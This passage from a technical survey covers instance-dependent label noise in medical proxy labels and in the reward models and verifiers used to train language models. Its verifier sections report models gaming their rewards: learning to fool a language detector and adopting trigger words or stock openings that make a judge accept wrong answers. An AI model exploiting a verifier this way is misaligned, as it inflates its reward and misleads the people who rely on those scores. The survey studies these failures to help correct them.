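*Part-dependent* noise lets the error rates differ between individuals but keeps them related. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) treats each input as a mixture of a few parts, each with its own matrix of error rates, and averages the matrices according to each part's share of the input. Suppose one pattern of health-care use has b = 0.2 and another has b = 0.4. A patient whose record is 70% the first pattern and 30% the second has b = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. The method learns the matrices from inputs whose true class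 is practically certain, so it needs such inputs for the different parts. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* argues that assumptions like this one work on some synthetic noise but do not cover real noise in general.

Knowing what causes the errors can help too. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides the input into features that determine the true label and features that contribute to the errors. It proves that a causal version of T(x) is identifiable if the developer can recover the second set. In the hospital case, laboratory results might belong to the first set and distance from a clinic to the second. Many features, such as the number of past appointments, would belong to both.

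### Errors that grow towards the decision boundary

People tend to make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan analysed this pattern in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, and published a journal version in 2018 as *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*. They assume that the error rates depend on the input only through a score that ranks cases in the same order as the true posterior. The rates must also meet three conditions:

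1. Both error rates rise or stay level as the true posterior approaches one half from either side.
2. The difference b − a never increases as the true posterior increases.
3. The sum a + b is below 1 for every input.

Under these conditions, a case with a higher true posterior always has a higher proxy posterior. For example, suppose annotators mislabel 35% of cases with a true posterior of 0.6 and 5% of cases with a true posterior of 0.95, with the same error rate for positives and negatives within each group. The proxy posteriors are then 0.53 and 0.905, which are in the same order as the true ones.

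Without the second condition, a proxy can reverse the order of the posteriors even if its errors grow towards the boundary as required. For example, a proxy might never flag a negative, but miss 10% of positives when the true posterior is 0.2 and 60% when it is 0.4. The proxy posteriors are then 0.18 and 0.16, so the cases more likely to be positive get the lower value.

When the proxy posterior ranks inputs in the same order as the true one, every cut-off on the true posterior has an equivalent cut-off on the proxy, so a threshold tuned on a clean set is enough. Menon and colleagues also prove that as a model's AUC on the proxy labels approaches the best possible, so does its AUC on the true labels. Convergence can be slow when a + b is close to 1 for some inputs.

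Menon and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Isotron, which alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting a non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities. It does not need to know the error rates. They trained it to tell handwritten 6s from 7s, with more label errors near the boundary, and compared it with a regularised linear model (ridge regression):

| Share of labels flipped | Ridge regression | Isotron |
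|---|---|---|
| 16.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 30.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 39.5% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| 44.6% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

The Isotron helped only when the labels were very noisy. The test also favoured the theory, because the researchers had removed images that a straight line could not separate comfortably.

Boundary noise, in which labeling errors are concentrated among borderline cases, is a reasonable model of careful annotators but a poor model of medical spending as a proxy for illness. Someone who is certainly ill but cannot reach a clinic may be much more likely to be mislabeled as healthy than a borderline patient who lives next door to one.

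### Learning the errors from reviewed health records

Hospitals often label conditions by applying automatic rules to electronic records, then have clinicians check a random sample of charts. *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) uses such a sample, called an alignment set, to learn which proxy labels are wrong. Every case in the set has both a proxy label and a true one, and the two must disagree for some cases.

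The method trains two networks. The main network predicts the true label from the input. The second takes the input and its proxy label, and predicts the probability β that the proxy label is correct. Training has two steps:

1. Train both networks on the alignment set alone.
2. Continue on all the data, alternating between the networks. While the second network is fixed, the main one trains on the proxy labels, each weighted by β, and on the true labels in the alignment set. Then the main network is fixed, and the second one learns to give high β to labels that match the main network's predictions. It also keeps training on the alignment set, since otherwise it could lower its loss by setting every β to zero.

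Weighting by β alone would reduce the influence of groups with many errors. If the average β is 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in another, 1,000 patients count as 900 in the first and 600 in the second. The method divides each group's weights by its average β, so both groups count as 1,000 again.

With perfect estimates of β, the weights correct the order of the two patients for whom a single threshold failed. A model fitted to the weighted proxy labels scores them 0.457 and 0.486, still below their true posteriors of 0.5 and 0.6. The scores are too low because the method discounts wrong labels without replacing them, and ill patients have more of the wrong labels. Tjandra and Wiens argue that, on average, the weighted loss equals the loss on true labels, but this holds only if the proxy is right equally often for every case in a group.

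They tested the method on five tasks from four datasets. The numbers of checked labels below follow from the shares they report.

| Task | Cases | Checked labels | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 5,000 | about 400 | synthetic majority and minority |
| Acute respiratory failure in intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 15,873 | about 250 | white and non-white patients |
| Shock in intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 19,342 | about 310 | white and non-white patients |
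| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 1,000 for training | 100 | men and women |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | 6,172 | about 490 | white and non-white defendants |

Half of the checked labels served as a validation set, and all the competing methods received the same true labels. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC. To measure gaps between groups, they averaged the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates at each threshold and subtracted the result from 1. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if the groups have identical rates at every threshold. Their main score, the harmonic mean of this area and the AUC, is low if either one is low.

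On respiratory failure, the method's combined score was 0.84 and the best alternative's was 0.81, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The combined score does not show how much of the gain came from accuracy and how much from smaller gaps between groups, which the synthetic tests measured separately. With 20% of the majority's labels wrong, the method ranked cases better than its competitors until the minority's label error rate reached 80%. It reduced the gap between groups more than most of them only when that rate was above 40%, and even then the part-dependent method was comparable.

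Performance fell noticeably only when the alignment set, which holds the checked labels, made up 3% of the training data or less. On the real datasets, the method beat its competitors when this share was below 5%, but the part-dependent method caught up at larger shares. The alignment set could also be somewhat unrepresentative, as results held up when the minority made up 20% to 80% of it.

These results are encouraging, but the errors were artificial and unusually easy to learn. The researchers gave each case a risk of mislabelling based on a random weighted sum of its features, then flipped the label of every case above a cut-off. The features therefore determined exactly which labels were wrong, and a simple boundary separated them from the rest. The researchers also flipped labels in both directions, whereas underdiagnosis, the problem that motivated the study, mostly mislabels positive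 patients as negative. Only about 4.5% of patients in the respiratory data were positive, so flipping 20% of all labels creates several false positives for every true positive. A sample of 250 charts would contain only about 11 positive patients, which is very few for learning whom the proxy misses.

### New evidence from 2026

Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, reduce the number of unknowns. They assume that the chance of a flip depends on the input but not on the true label, so each case needs one error value f(x) instead of a matrix. Putting a = b = f(x) into the backward correction from the section on modelling errors gives the substitute loss

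[(1 − f(x)) · ℓ(proxy label) − f(x) · ℓ(other label)]/(1 − 2f(x)).

With f(x) = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss on the proxy label minus 0.33 times the loss on the other label. The paper gives several inexpensive ways to estimate f(x) and reports that the method generalises well on image, audio and tabular data, with both neural networks and gradient-boosted trees.

Even with a single flip rate f(x) for each case, there is one equation with two unknowns, the flip rate and the probability of the true label, so estimating f(x) requires a further assumption. The single-rate model also excludes proxies that err mainly in one direction, such as spending. Where it does hold and flip rates are below one half, the best classifier for the proxy labels is also the best for the true labels. The correction is then useful for obtaining accurate probabilities, or when the classifier being trained is too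 simple or the data too limited to reach the best one.

To test how existing methods cope with noisy labels, Islam and colleagues built 90 settings, with 45 for CIFAR-10, 30 for handwritten digits and 15 for Adult. They degraded inputs in known ways, such as adding blur or deleting values, and had four or five different models label the results. For each case, they used the prediction of one randomly chosen model as the noisy label.

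They measure how much the errors depend on the individual case by taking the mean squared distance between each example's label probabilities and the average for its true class. This measure is zero under class-conditional noise. Suppose the models label one cat "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, and are evenly split on another. The average for the two cats is 0.7 and 0.3, and each cat's squared distance from it is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The measure was positive in every CIFAR-10 setting.

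The next table compares CIFAR-10 settings with PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which unreliable models label undamaged images. In every row, the learner trained on undamaged images, and only the labels differed.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Case dependence | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, high noise | 47.8% | 0.152 | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
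| Low contrast | 47.3% | 0.140 | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Pixel noise | 49.2% | 0.171 | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Heavy pixelation | 58.2% | 0.219 | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

In the first three rows, plain training loses at most about 4 points between settings, while Co-Teaching loses more than 20. The direction of the errors explains this better than the error rate or the amount of case dependence, since the low-contrast setting is slightly below PL-IDN on both of those. Pixel noise raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. Co-Teaching and DivideMix treat labels that are easy to fit as probably correct, but consistent errors like these are also easy to fit.

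The severe settings may exaggerate the problem for human annotators, because the settings closest to real human disagreement all involved mild damage. At low and medium error rates, the two benchmarks led to similar conclusions about the methods. But the results are relevant to automatic labels, and to any proxy that repeatedly puts one group in the wrong class.

The third piece of evidence is Li and colleagues' November 2026 check for wrong labels, described in the section on post-shifting. As a network memorises a wrong label, the parameter changes from training on that example shrink towards zero, but their pattern remains. The check uses only this pattern.

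They trained networks on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N until the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong ones. The check then separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for older scores such as the loss. Auditing 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds. The share of examples it flags also gives an estimate of the overall error rate:

| Labels | True share wrong | Estimate from the check | Estimate from the model's disagreement with its labels |
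|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 39.4% | 28.9% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random errors | 58.4% | 54.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

This does not contradict the theory, because the check assumes that the correctly labelled examples of a class share features that the mislabelled ones lack. When this assumption fails, the check misses more errors. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. On a set of images labelled by many people, it found 39% of the errors on images where at least 90% of annotators agreed on the true class, and 11% to 18% of the errors on the others.

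The check is therefore weakest on ambiguous cases, where case-dependent errors are most likely. It also assumes that each input has a definite class. If a patient has a 50% chance of serious illness, a model can't tell from the record whether the label is wrong. The check is good for choosing which labels an annotator should review, but the share of labels it flags in each group is not a reliable estimate of that group's error rate.

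### Consequences for the five views

Training on proxy labels without correcting them is still defensible when the errors come from careful annotators, because mistakes that cluster near the decision boundary preserve the ranking and often the best answer. The relative signal strength from the section on ignoring noise describes when this works, but calculating it requires the true posterior, which proxy labels cannot provide.

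*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) defends constant error rates on the grounds that the assumption has worked in practice, even where noise may vary between cases. This weakens the case for modelling the errors but does not remove it. A rough correction can be better than none. In the two invented patient groups, a single correction with b = 0.3 lowers the true posterior needed for a "yes" from 0.6 to 0.43 in one and from 0.82 to 0.59 in the other. Both cut-offs are then closer to the correct value of 0.5, but the groups are still treated differently.

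Post-shifting has the same limit unless the developer sets separate thresholds for the right groups. Reweighting and fine-tuning can also correct the ranking within a group, but only if the clean set is large enough to reveal how the errors vary.

*Regretful decisions under label noise* shows that standard methods can perform well across a population while exposing individual patients to "a lottery of mistakes". It proposes training many models, each on a different plausible corrected version of the dataset, to estimate how likely a mistake is for each person. A hospital could refer patients to a doctor when the models disagree about them. The developer still has to assume a pattern of label errors to produce the corrected versions, so the estimates leave out any uncertainty about whether that pattern is right.

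### Testing a proxy on the clean set

With a clean set that has both labels, the developer can test directly whether the proxy's errors differ between groups by measuring its false-negative and false-positive rates in each. Suppose each of two groups has 50 seriously ill patients, and the proxy misses 20% of them in one group and 40% in the other. The standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the 20-point difference is just over twice that. If 10% of patients are seriously ill, finding 50 of them in each group requires reviewing about 500 records per group. Distinguishing 20% from 30% requires about 150 seriously ill patients, or 1,500 records, per group.

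Equal error rates across a few groups do not rule out variation within them. If the proxy preserves the ranking, the true posterior depends on the input only through the proxy posterior, so two patients with the same proxy posterior must have the same chance of illness, whatever else is in their records. As a broader test, the developer can fit a curve that predicts the true label from the model's score, then add other variables, such as distance from a clinic. If one of them clearly improves predictions on held-out clean labels, no single threshold can fully correct the model.

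The hospital algorithm fails a version of this test because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. That comparison used data from tens of thousands of patients. A developer with a smaller clean set needs about 200 patients from each group near a given score to detect a difference between a 50% and a 60% chance of illness at that score, though fitting a curve lets the developer combine evidence from patients across the whole range of scores.

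The test can also fail because the model estimates the proxy posterior badly, so the developer should first check whether the extra variable also improves predictions of the proxy label. If it improves only predictions of the true label, the developer can use it to decide where to set separate thresholds or which coefficients to retrain. If several variables matter and their effects depend on one another, the hospital probably needs many more reviewed records or a better proxy.

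## Whether the errors stay the same once a model is optimised against the proxy

When developers train a language model to raise a proxy score, the model writes the outputs that the proxy scores. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or the proxy overrates them. By contrast, a classifier that predicts illness from health records does not change the records, although people may change them if they learn how it scores patients.

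Developers usually optimise a model against a proxy with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The proxy may be a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. It may also be a *verifier*, which marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by running tests on a program.

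### How optimisation selects the proxy's errors

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which a model can respond to a prompt with one of three outputs. The proxy reward mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that the third output has a lot of.

| Output | Share before training | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
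| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average true quality before training is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The proxy looks reliable on these outputs. When two randomly drawn outputs differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because they are nearly always the first and the second.

Training normally maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is λ times the *KL divergence*, the average over the new model's outputs of ln(new probability/old probability). The best solution multiplies each output's original share by exp(proxy reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the two ends of the path, and the formula fills in the rest:

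| λ | Share of the third output | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Optimisation helps at first because it mainly replaces the second output with the first. Once the second has almost disappeared, optimisation can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing the first output with the third, which is the worst of the three. From then on the proxy reward rises while true quality falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

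A developer who labelled 100 outputs before training would see the third one twice on average, and would miss it about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). If its original share were 0.1%, the developer would miss it 90% of the time, but strong enough optimisation would still converge on it.

The same happens without retraining. In *best-of-n sampling*, the developer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In this example, the best of four has an average true quality of 0.84. With n = 100, the third output, which the proxy overrates the most, appears in 87% of the batches and wins each time, so average quality falls to 0.47.

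### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

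The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, its change from the starting point followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to 60,000.

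Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not. When the language model being trained had 6 billion parameters, it gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold reward achievable at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

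Their analysis also distinguishes errors that make the true reward fall from errors that don't. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, selecting outputs with a higher proxy reward selects partly for noise, but the expected true reward still rises. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, it rises by half a point for each point of proxy reward. Such noise therefore makes the proxy overestimate the true reward of the selected outputs, but cannot make the expected true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it where extra length no longer helps.

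The gold model was itself a neural network whose mistakes may resemble those of the proxies, so the measured curves may not apply to human raters. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements serve as the true reward. Penalising length did not remove the overoptimisation.

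### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by treating the task as a choice among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above average. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about the others, so no method can reliably do better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. If K is the KL divergence from the original model and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

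σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

They also prove that some choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit, even when the preferences are noisy.

The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. With ten times as many comparisons, K can usefully rise by about ln 10, or 2.3. Doubling the maximum gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with a thousand would need about a trillion.

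To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached. With the smallest proxy model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish it from √(ln M), but √(ln M) fitted better in the tests with larger proxies and noiseless labels. The pattern also held when noise reversed 33.6% of the preference labels.

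The theory better explains why performance levels off than why it later falls. In the proof, the proxy gives an average reward to every response it has no data on, so optimisation does not favour those responses. But a real reward model extrapolates, and may give its highest scores to responses it has no data on.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to very capable agents that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. They assume that most of the extreme outcomes such an agent could cause are far worse than the present. Under these conditions, an agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of information about what its designers want. Random behaviour is safe because it achieves very little, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable outcomes.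 This theorem concerns idealised agents and depends heavily on the assumption about extreme outcomes, but it is consistent with the measurements showing that moderate optimisation can be better than none or a great deal.

### Verifiers that make random errors

A verifier's errors are again false positives and false negatives, at rates a and b. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a common training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

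A correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 − a − b. This is the same factor that shrinks the gap between posteriors under class-conditional noise. If w is the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards, the simplest version of their model gives

dw/dt = −η · [(1 − a − b)/s] · w²(1 − w)².

Apart from the minus sign and 1 − a − b, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of 1 − a − b determines the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors in a better-than-chance verifier affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up.

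They tested this on Python programming tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model that solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random, with fixed rates, for 1,410 training steps:

| 1 − a − b | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
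| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim about the end point is less certain, because the runs with noisy verifiers were still behind when training stopped, and it is unclear whether they would have caught up. The third and fourth rows also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives when 1 − a − b is the same.

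Other experiments mostly agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, a different model collapsed at 30% flips, although 1 − a − b was 0.4. So a positive value does not guarantee that a particular model will learn.

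### Verifiers with errors a model can trigger

A model cannot learn to cause random label flips, but when errors depend on a recognisable feature of the answer, it can learn to include or avoid that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known. With a perfect verifier, the models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%.

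Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predicted. False negatives that depended on the form of the answer also mostly delayed it. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so the false-negative rate b started close to 1. One model switched to Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. The false-negative rate then fell quickly, and both models improved.

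False positives had the opposite effect. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, *a* rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below that of clean training. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. One word led to a harmless change of style, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. Another led the model to adopt a method that produced arbitrary numbers, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

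The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes on the untrained model's answers, but training with it gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

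An invented example shows how a model can get worse even though 1 − a − b is positive. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct. A hundred of the answers share a style, and only five of those are correct. The verifier accepts everything in that style and otherwise makes no mistakes. It accepts 95 of the 800 wrong answers, so a = 0.12, b = 0 and 1 − a − b = 0.88. By that measure the verifier is excellent. But answers in the style always earn 1, while the others earn 195/900 = 0.22 on average, so training favours the style. If the model comes to write every answer in that style, accuracy falls from 20% to 5% and a rises to 1.

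The formula from Rad and colleagues doesn't capture this because it assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here, some wrong answers earn more reward than a typical attempt at a correct one. If 40% of the answers in the style had been correct, the same process would have raised accuracy to 40%, where it would have plateaued.

Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with many trigger phrases. For each phrase, they measured how common it was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average according to a perfect verifier. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with better answers tended to spread during training and also caused a plateau, while those that went with worse answers became rarer still and did no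 damage.

### A test with real, leaky unit tests

Egashira and colleagues designed their verifier's errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. A later project wrote about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extra ones as the verifier, and specified the main analyses before collecting the data.

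After 400 steps, the model trained with the extra tests was 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks than the one trained with the leaky tests. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.75 points, within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance, and two other model families also stayed within the margin. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer watching only that reward would have overestimated the model.

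The false positives also stayed much as they were before training. Their share of the model's answers was already at its long-run level in the first steps and did not grow. Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model to find the tasks where this verifier accepted wrong programs. The results predicted well where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

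These results may not generalise far, because the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the training was short. The original tests also passed fewer incorrect outputs than the comparison suggests. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives for the main model confirmed real mistakes in only 47.6% of them.

### Why the results differ

The three verifier studies are consistent if we consider how much a model gains from rewarded mistakes. With random flips, it gains nothing by favouring one kind of wrong answer, because all kinds are equally likely to be rewarded. With the trigger words, one habit earns the full reward on every question and is much easier to learn than arithmetic, which at first succeeds only a fifth of the time.

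Leaky unit tests offer no such shortcut, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is normally useless for the next. In the largest group of false positives that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passes also gets the same proxy reward as a correct one, and by the formula in Gans's example, outputs with equal proxy rewards keep their relative shares however strong the optimisation is. Suppose 40% of a model's programs for some task are correct, 5% are wrong but pass, and 55% fail. Full optimisation would leave 89% correct and 11% wrong. The false-positive rate would rise from 8% to 100%, because every remaining wrong program would pass, but the model would still be much better. The third output in Gans's example does more damage because its proxy reward is higher than that of the best output.

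The amount of optimisation also matters. In Gans's example, a rare, bad output eventually dominates, but the rare, bad triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments disappeared. A model that writes four answers per question seldom produces a rare trigger, so training has few chances to reward it before better answers replace it. Stronger or longer optimisation could find errors that a short run misses, which is one reason Zhang's result may not hold for larger models.

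Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also report that existing verifiers can have exploitable errors. In one study, a language model used as the judge tended to accept answers with certain stock openings, and after training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of such an opening. In another, five of ten otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems collapsed, so whether a model finds the error can depend on chance.

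### Exploitable errors as instance-dependent noise

In label-noise terms, an exploitable error is instance-dependent noise in which the model's answers determine the instances. Each input x is a question paired with an answer, and the verifier's error rate depends on x. The rate at each x can stay fixed throughout training while the overall rate a changes, because a is the average over the wrong answers the model currently gives. If the errors are random flips, a stays the same, because the error rate is the same for every wrong answer.

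A clean set drawn before training measures the old average. In the invented example with 1,000 answers, it would give a = 0.12, and a correction using that figure would still give every accepted answer the same reward, so the bad style would keep winning. Importance weighting could in principle adjust the clean set to the new mix of outputs, but the weights quickly become extreme. Once Gans's third output has gone from 2% of outputs to all of them, each labelled example of it needs a weight of 50 and all other examples need a weight of zero. A clean set of 100 would then contain about two useful labels on average, and none 13% of the time.

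The same number of labels is far more useful if the developer collects them during training. At λ = 0.01, average true quality in Gans's example has passed its peak but is still above its starting value. The third output now makes up 23% of what the model produces, so about 23 of every 100 new labels would be for that output.

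## Repairing a reward while a model is trained on it

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can correct its rewards with the same algebra as the backward correction for labels. Let r be the true reward for an answer (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong) and r̃ the reward from the verifier. As with posteriors, the average of r̃ is a + (1 − a − b) · r. Subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a − b gives the corrected reward

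(r̃ − a)/(1 − a − b),

which equals r on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, applied this correction to language models learning mathematics.

Suppose wrong answers pass 10% of the time (a = 0.1) and right answers fail 20% of the time (b = 0.2). The corrected reward is then 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for a pass and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a fail. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for right answers and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for wrong ones.

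With a worse verifier, the rewards are still correct on average, but each one is less informative. When a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, a pass gets a reward of 2.33 and a fail gets −1, and the variance of a right answer's reward is about eight times as large as before.

The order of the calculations also matters, because GRPO's normalisation can cancel the correction. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers pass, the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14 also become 1, 1, −1 and −1. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues avoid this by correcting after the normalisation.

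### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which changes how strongly each answer pushes the model so that the average push points in the same direction as it would with true rewards. The developer needs to know b but not a. For example, a developer could give each pass a weight of b and each fail a weight of −(1 − b). With b = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and the average weight for right answers is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If a is 0.1, the average for wrong answers is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, so wrong answers become less likely and right answers become more likely. If a is 0.3 instead, the average for wrong answers is −0.5, which slows learning but does not change its direction.

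Estimating b during training is practical when the verifier is a set of rules, because such verifiers err mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck about 10% of the rejections. Suppose the rules accept 500 of 1,000 answers, all of them right, and the small model finds that 10 of 50 rechecked rejections were right. That suggests about 100 of the 500 rejected answers were right, so b is about 100/600 = 0.17.

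The model that does the rechecking can also be wrong. Cai and colleagues measured an LLM verifier on MATH-500 that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those error rates, a developer who relied on rechecking would estimate about 218 wrongful rejections instead of 100, and would estimate b as 0.30. The developer therefore needs some true labels to check the rechecking model.

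When false negatives depended on the format of the answer, forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. Cai and colleagues report that models learned faster with forward correction than with backward correction, and that training with forward correction stayed stable under heavier noise. Uncorrected errors could also damage unrelated abilities. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

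### Noise-corrected GRPO

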